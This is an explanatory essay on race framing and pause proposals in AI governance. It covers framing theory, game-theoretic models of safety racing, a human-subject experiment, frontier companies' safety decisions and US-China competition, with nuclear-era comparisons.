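# Race Framing and Fixed-Duration Pauses in AI Governance

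## What race framing and fixed-duration pauses are

Race framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest that one company or country will win and the others will lose. A fixed-duration pause is a halt to some AI development for a period set in advance, such as six months. Both ideas come up in arguments over how governments should treat frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, known as frontier models. People who speak of a race usually want faster development and lighter rules, while people who ask for a pause usually want time for safety research, laws and institutions to catch up.

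In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons could start a global AI arms race, as Paul Scharre recalled in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, records that in 2017 Vladimir Putin said the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China set itself the goal of leading the field by 2030. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In July 2025, the US government published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". A year later, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked for the tools to control the speed of progress in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

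A frame is a description that selects some features of a situation and so suggests a response to it. Scholars do not agree on a single definition, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, but the communication scholar Robert Entman gave a useful one. In a passage reproduced in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, he describes framing as selecting parts of "a perceived reality" and making them prominent in a text, to lead the reader towards a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Race framing can do all four. The problem is falling behind, the cause is a rival's effort or one's own regulators, the moral judgment is that the wrong winner would be a disaster, and the remedy is speed. Whatever the rivals have in common, such as an interest in avoiding accidents, gets less attention.

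People don't always use the word "race" with this frame. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, used it for a race that nobody wins. Gao described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and concluded that everyone should coordinate to slow down.

### The claims inside the word "race"

Someone who says that two countries are in an AI race is usually claiming that the countries compete, that the first to finish gains a decisive and lasting advantage, and that speed therefore matters more than care. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can accept one claim without accepting the next.

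Hardly anyone disputes that companies and countries are competing over AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) described research groups competing for a limited pool of talent and governments announcing plans to lead. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The decisive advantage is much more contested. The case for it usually rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and on superintelligence, which would far surpass them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the reasoning, though it opposes racing. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and the leading country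 might get too far ahead to catch before anyone could respond. Washington policymakers came to call this lead a "decisive strategic advantage", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) disagree. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they attribute those leads to factories and to know-how that is hard to write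 down. They also concede that self-improving AI is the best argument for a durable lead, but respond that technological effort normally brings diminishing returns.

That answer dates from May 2026. By September, Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier company Anthropic, was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Faster progress alone does not settle the question, since a follower can speed up too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and whether that lead is decisive depends on how much an AI system can improve itself in that time. Those who want to win also disagree about what winning means. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said it meant that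 "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a contest for market share with no obvious end.

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, states the third claim bluntly in a line quoted by Arbel and Tokson: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.) *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this claim does not follow from how much the winner stands to gain. The race looks necessary if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival. The paper argues that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because a state about to lose has a motive to attack first and the winner may end up with a system it cannot control.

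Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easiest to see with payoffs. Let *R* be what a state gets if both sides hold back, *T* if it races alone, *P* if both race, and *S* if it alone holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a trust dilemma *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome, and a state races only because it fears that the other will. It does better to hold back if it puts the probability of the rival's restraint above

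(*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. Talk of a race affects a government's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. A government convinced that its rival is racing as fast as it can will put that probability near zero and race too, even though both sides would rather not. This is also how people can be racing without good reason. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that AI developers say they are racing and behave accordingly, but doubts that going fast is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

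### Companies, states and arms

A race between companies differs from a race between states in who can stop it. Companies in one country answer to one government, which can bind all of them with the same rule. Scharre draws a comparison with financial markets, where regulators use "circuit breakers" to halt trading for a set period when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them and must reach agreement themselves. The two races are also measured differently. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* suggests revenue and market share as measures for companies. For national strategic advantage, it finds so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. The two races are easy to confuse because a company can cite the race with China when its closest competitor is another American company.

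"Arms race" has a narrower meaning. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time, and because of each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Wallace's test concerns military spending as a whole, and AI was too small a part of it to matter. By one estimate, the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. AI's share was small even though its funding was growing quickly. Transformer, using a narrower count, reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion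 in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. The test also leaves out private investment, which accounts for most AI spending.

Another reason scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI as a whole is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that "technology race" is the more common term. It also finds agreement that a technology race could contain an arms race in military uses of AI. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race* summarizes a study by Stefka Schmid and colleagues that places AI competition between an arms race and an innovation race, with economic, security and status motives all present.

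Scharre sees a security dilemma in military AI, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another, which responds in kind. This can happen without a surge in spending. If one army lets machines make faster decisions, its opponent may feel forced to do the same, and both may end up with less control over a war than before. Scharre also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure is not harmful in itself, since it may deter an attack. It becomes harmful when the rival's response leaves both worse off.

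### What a pause proposal has to settle

Anyone who proposes a pause has to say what stops, who stops, for how long, and what ends the halt.

A pause often applies to training above some threshold of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" of this kind. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a broader halt in which companies would have to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside users, leaving none for building better ones. Finke observes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Two six-month pauses could therefore stop very different amounts of work.

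A pause may apply to one company, every company in a country, or every country that signs a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for worldwide enforcement, on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Finke considers a treaty that the NATO countries and China sign but some weaker states do not.

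A fixed-duration pause has a set length and ends on a set date. A conditional pause begins or ends when a stated condition is met, whatever the date. It might start when a model shows a dangerous ability, or end when experts agree that a safety method works. In Finke's comparison, everyone can verify that a date has arrived, but the date doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A condition can track the danger more closely, but the parties may disagree about whether it has been met. A design can also combine the two, as in a stock exchange's circuit breaker, where a fall in prices triggers a halt of fixed length.

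Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development, though usage varies. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Lifland and colleagues define it as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives, and they count a temporary pause among the possible means. The narrower sense, which excludes pauses, is more useful because some people support pacing but reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for speed limits. Like a pause, a pacing rule has to specify whom it binds and what it measures, but it needs a permitted rate instead of an end date.

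### How such talk could affect governance

Talk of races and pauses could affect AI governance by changing what developers, rival states, and lawmakers choose to do, what the public thinks, and how people use time.

Developers who believe that a rival is close may test less and release sooner. Testing hours, safety budgets, release dates and internal records could provide evidence of this, particularly if they change after news about a rival but not after other news. As an example of good evidence from another field, Scharre cites US government investigators, who found that "schedule pressures" led the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline. Developers can rush without a rival, so a shortcut at an AI company is not necessarily an effect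 of racing.

Evidence that race framing affects rival states would be a change in their conduct after another government declares a race, such as higher spending or bringing chips under state control, ideally with documents that give the declaration as the reason. Remarks by individuals are weaker evidence. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American Action Plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safeguards, but this is a secondhand account of one person's judgment.

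Lawmakers leave a better record, in votes, amendments and speeches, but their speeches are easy to overinterpret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the race narrative as both a description and a political tool, and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China and not burden developers with European-style rules. The quotation shows how Cruz defended his position, but not that the race frame led him to it. Showing that would require votes that changed, or similar bills that lawmakers opposed without using the race argument.

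Researchers can test the effects of these messages most cleanly on public opinion, by randomly assigning people to read about a race, a pause or neither and comparing their answers. But reading one paragraph in a survey differs from hearing the same message for years, and a change in opinion may never influence legislators.

The last route concerns how much time people think they have. If they expect the race to end soon, a law, a new institution or a long research program may seem bound to come too late, and funders may not back it. A pause could make the same work seem worth starting. Evidence for this effect would come from comparing the work people abandon, begin or finish with what they would have done anyway. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time", and that today's models are capable enough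 for safety researchers to learn a great deal from them. On that view, the value of a delay depends on its timing as well as its length.

Outside the survey experiments, a frame's effect is hard to separate from that of the competition it describes. Real competition makes people both talk about a race and hurry, so the two would rise together even if the talk had no effect. Talk of a race can also intensify competition. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. People who want lighter rules for other reasons also have a motive to choose the frame that helps them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk, but accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy.

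The most informative cases are those in which belief in a race does not match the actual competition. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (2022), Haydn Belfield and a co-author conclude from the history of nuclear weapons that fears of a race can be overblown, and that states sometimes arm in ways that poorly match the threat they face. AI may be another such case. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Transformer finds no mention of AGI in the country's main plan for AI. If they are right, American haste toward AGI owes more to what Americans believe about the Chinese government than to what that government is doing. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI, and American companies are also competing with one another, so some of the haste would remain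 without that belief.

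## How belief in a close race changes developers' safety choices

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of how a close rival can lead developers to skimp on safety. A journal published the paper in 2016, and economists were still citing it in their models of AI races ten years later.

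In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, which is worth 1 − *e* to the losers. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would rather have the disaster than lose.

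### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by *D*. The model measures capability and safety in the same units, so if *D* = 0.2, the leader can set its safety level 0.2 above the laggard's and still tie.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can undercut the leader by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*, which wins the race and is worth almost *s* − *D*. Undercutting pays when

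*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. This matches the result in the paper, where Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams reducing their precautions a little at a time, each in response to the other, until neither can gain by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *D*/*e*.

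If *D* = 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader can set its safety level at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. The laggard has no reason to undercut, since accepting defeat is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and winning would require a safety level below 0.6. If enmity rises to 1 with skills unchanged, accepting defeat is worth nothing. The laggard will then undercut whenever it can win with a safety level above zero, so the leader must lower its own level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The same team wins in both cases, and the risk increases entirely because the laggard minds losing more.

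A smaller lead has a similar effect. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2.

### More rivals and more information

The full model allows any number of teams, *n*, and each draws its capability at random between 0 and *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *µ* as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When *µ* is high, capability decides the race and cutting corners on safety helps a team little.

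More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which narrows as teams join. More information usually raises the danger too, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call counter-intuitive. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
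| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, *ε*. If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, the cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which means total safety for two teams here.

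Once capabilities are public, the leader learns how close the runner-up is. With two teams and these values, three quarters of the time the lead is smaller than 1 and the leader cuts its precautions. Larger leads can't make up for this, because a team that already takes every precaution can't add more.

The pattern has exceptions. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also make the race safer when capability is private and *µ* is high, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but real companies publish test scores and sell their models, so they can hardly avoid learning about each other.

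### What race framing could change

Race framing can change what developers believe about the enmity between them, the size of the lead and the number of rivals, but it doesn't make their engineers more skilled.

Someone who says that the wrong winner would be a disaster is in effect asking the audience to set enmity, *e*, near 1. In the two-team case, the laggard's enmity limits the leader's safety, because the laggard decides whether to undercut. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works if enmity differs between teams, as long as the leader still wants to win. A leading company might therefore cut its testing because of how it thinks its rivals feel about losing. Hostile talk in the laggard's country could have this effect even if nobody at the leading company shares it.

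Beliefs about the lead matter in the same way. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. If it wrongly believes that the lead is 0.1, it will choose 0.2. It wins either way, but the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. Race framing could also lower the danger if it persuades a leader that its lead is larger than it had thought.

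If every team's position is known, the number of rivals has no separate effect, because only the runner-up threatens the leader. The number matters more when capabilities are uncertain. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, a team that believes it is one of four competitors chooses half the safety level it would choose if it believed it was one of two. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope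 to win.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model has one winner and one prize, and in it a closer race is more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe qualify this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where two states can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying while it is behind, and the danger falls when it draws level. A government that learns its rival is catching up may therefore face more danger or less, depending on how hostile the two sides are.

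The prize for finishing first may also be smaller than the model assumes. Arbel and Tokson describe leaks of knowledge, and an article in Lawfare notes that AI products have few network effects. They don't become much more useful as more people use them, so an early leader can't easily lock customers in. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that some firms delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' mistakes, although a large enough first-mover advantage still produces premature releases. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the limiting case in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish later and leave things out.

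Safety also does not always slow a team down. Customers may pay for reliable systems, and a company that expects lawsuits has its own reasons for care, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It concludes that the effect of competition needs evidence in each setting. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out when a developer's own risk is enough to make it choose safety. In their model, unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but have a probability *p* of losing everything they have gained. If the race is short, everyone does better with safe development when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, because the extra speed no longer makes up for the losses. Safe development spreads without regulation only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, a total of one and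 a half prizes, while a safe developer gets half a prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps between them, because above 0.78 developers are careful without it, and below 0.33 developers as a group gain from taking the risk. The lower threshold is based only on the developers' own gains and losses, so it would fall if the calculation included harm to the rest of society. Believing that the race is short also affects safety choices. In a long race, the income earned at each step outweighs the final prize, and safe developers usually prevail, as do those who start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

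In the Armstrong model, each team chooses only once, so teams cannot copy each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond that knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops at some distance beyond safety knowledge and waits. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Race framing could change behavior most in this middle range.

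*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, shows how much those expectations can matter. In its model, each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that will never stop, and learns that a rival has stopped only after a delay. In one case, the risk is high enough that each firm would stop at once if the other did. If the firms in this case have little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust they may or may not stop, and with a great deal of trust they almost always stop. As in the trust dilemma, talk of a rival that will never slow down makes stopping less likely.

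Repeated play also changes the advice about secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. By contrast, ignorance was the safest condition in the one-shot model. Openness also has a drawback in *Racing to Ruin*, since a firm that can quickly detect when its rival stops may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. So neither publishing capabilities nor concealing them is safer in every race.

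Racing can reduce safety even if no company drops a test. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves researchers less time to work with AI systems at each level of capability. Gan estimates this effect by holding each company's safety effort fixed and varying only the share of compute it uses to build better models. In this estimate, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they follow a common rule that serves them best as a group, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If they keep racing but each uses 25% of its compute for safety, five times as much as before, the chance falls only to 54%.

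Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them as inputs to the model. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the assumed speed. The results therefore show how much would be lost by racing if the scenario were right, but not whether companies are racing this hard. In the model, if one developer holds back alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit of a common rule is lost. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about a single firm's restraint, provided that its rivals find the commitment credible.

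### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as such models predict. They paired 338 online participants, who played companies in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, participants chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

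The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them: among participants who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had played safe.

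The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, being ahead was associated with safer choices, but the result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate linked being ahead to less safe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their hypotheses failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much unsafe development people would choose without one.

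### What companies have done

The clearest sign that companies consider rivals' positions when making safety decisions is a change to Anthropic's own rules. In February 2026, the company revised its promise to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing the news site Axios, reports that Anthropic will now hold back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to the leader's position in the two-team case, where a larger lead allows more safety. The rule also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, so a mistaken belief in a close race could change its decision. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, attributes the revision to competitive pressure. However, the weaker wording does not show that Anthropic has skipped any safety tests.

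An earlier case involved a model that was days from its planned release. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team worried that people could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help make bioweapons unless it had the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the company was then hurrying to keep up with competitors who were rushing out their own models. But the warning alone doesn't show that Anthropic did less safety work than it would have without rivals.

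Company leaders say that rivals keep them moving faster than they would like. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI see the situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. These statements fit the models, though executives who want to move fast for other reasons would also have a reason to blame competitors.

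Money is one such reason. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and needed ever better models to justify them. Competition adds to that pressure, since customers can leave for cheaper models, but a company without a close rival would still owe its investors a return. It is similarly hard to separate competition from other motives in complaints from staff. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, and researchers there said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three workers fired by OpenAI say the company punished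 them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. None of these reports identifies a test that a company dropped because of a rival.

Some companies have also accepted delays. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a recent model to allow more work on security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. In August 2026, according to Voss, OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after researchers rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's safety framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of their work. OpenAI accepted this disruption without any agreement obliging its competitors to stop.

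These delays suggest that a company in a race won't always give up safety for speed. They are easier to explain if a dangerous AI system can hurt its own developer, as in the model by Han and colleagues, than if all the harm is shared. Competition may still have shortened the delays.

Amodei makes a similar distinction in his plan for pacing. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its competitors did. It made no such commitment to limit the rate of progress, which Amodei says requires coordination across the industry. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, reflects the same distinction. As Gan notes, it provides for safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes.

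## Whether talk of a race between states creates or speeds one

No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so each has to guess whether the other will hold back, and race framing can influence that guess. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the framing is dangerous even if nobody is racing, and they distinguished three dangers.

Talk of a race can be dangerous even when no race exists. People who believe they are in a race may treat public consultation and careful rule-making as delays, come to see the other country as an enemy, and start a real race. An actual race rewards developers for cutting corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Victory is also dangerous, since the winner could hold enormous power over everyone else.

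Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) goes further. As quoted by Rendall and colleagues, it concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke set out evidence for this view in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and regard today's methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and want AI mainly to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that the race to AGI is between American companies.

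In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues consider what would happen if American talk of a race persuaded China to join it. The "triple risk" in their title is that the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of the resulting AI.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let machines make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Katzke and Futerman also warned that a state about to lose might attack first. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would: both countries have nuclear weapons, sabotage might not work, and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Taiwan, which makes a large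 share of the world's advanced chips, is already a flashpoint. Officials who dismiss superintelligence may also fail to take precautions against it.

### From a statement to a response

Race framing can lead to actual racing through the security dilemma. Suppose an American president says that the United States must win the AI race. Chinese officials have to decide whether the president is talking to voters, describing a program already under way, or announcing an intention to dominate China. If they can't tell, they may prepare for the worst by paying for domestic chips or bringing research under state control. American officials then see these preparations but not the reason for them, and take them as proof that China was racing all along.

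Any step in this chain can fail. Chinese officials may dismiss the statement as domestic politics, lack the chips to respond, or do only what they had already planned. The middle step is harder with AI than with other weapons because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles or aircraft, and tests of them are imprecise. A government that can't measure its rival's strength has to rely more on what the rival says.

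Boasting about a lead can alarm a rival as much as promising to catch up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) writes that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

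### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

Two episodes from nuclear history show how far a country can go because of a mistaken belief about a rival. With this history in mind, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl urged policymakers in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* to examine such claims "dispassionately and rationally".

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But by 1942 the German army had decided a bomb would come too late for the war. German research stayed small while the Manhattan Project grew to employ more than 100,000 people. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat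 left the project around that time, but almost all the other scientists stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945.

Fear of a German bomb clearly sped up the Manhattan Project, which continued after the reason for that fear had gone. The episode is weaker evidence that public talk of a race speeds one up. The American program was secret, so Germany could not respond to it. The Soviet Union learned of it from spies, and its own bomb program was a response to the American work, without any American declaration to prompt it.

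Talk mattered more in the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger of falling behind. In September 1961, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers with the help of satellite photographs. The true number was about four, and the United States was already ahead.

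The American buildup continued anyway and eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Historians often cite Khrushchev's wish to close the real gap as one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the following year. This is close to the full chain, from a boast to a mistaken inference, a buildup and a dangerous response. However, the boast does not explain the whole buildup, because bargaining with Congress and the Air Force also influenced the number of American missiles.

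### What the United States and China have done since 2017

American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan to lead the field by 2030. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

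In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer attributes the administration's approach partly to its belief in a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed the goal, and later let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China with conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that even the US government has not raced consistently.

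After eight years of American talk of a race, China did not appear to have begun a crash program for AGI. Transformer found no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, which a large state-led project would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, a cautious phrase that commits the government to little. Chinese experts set up a national AI safety association with government support in February 2025, and Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that summer.

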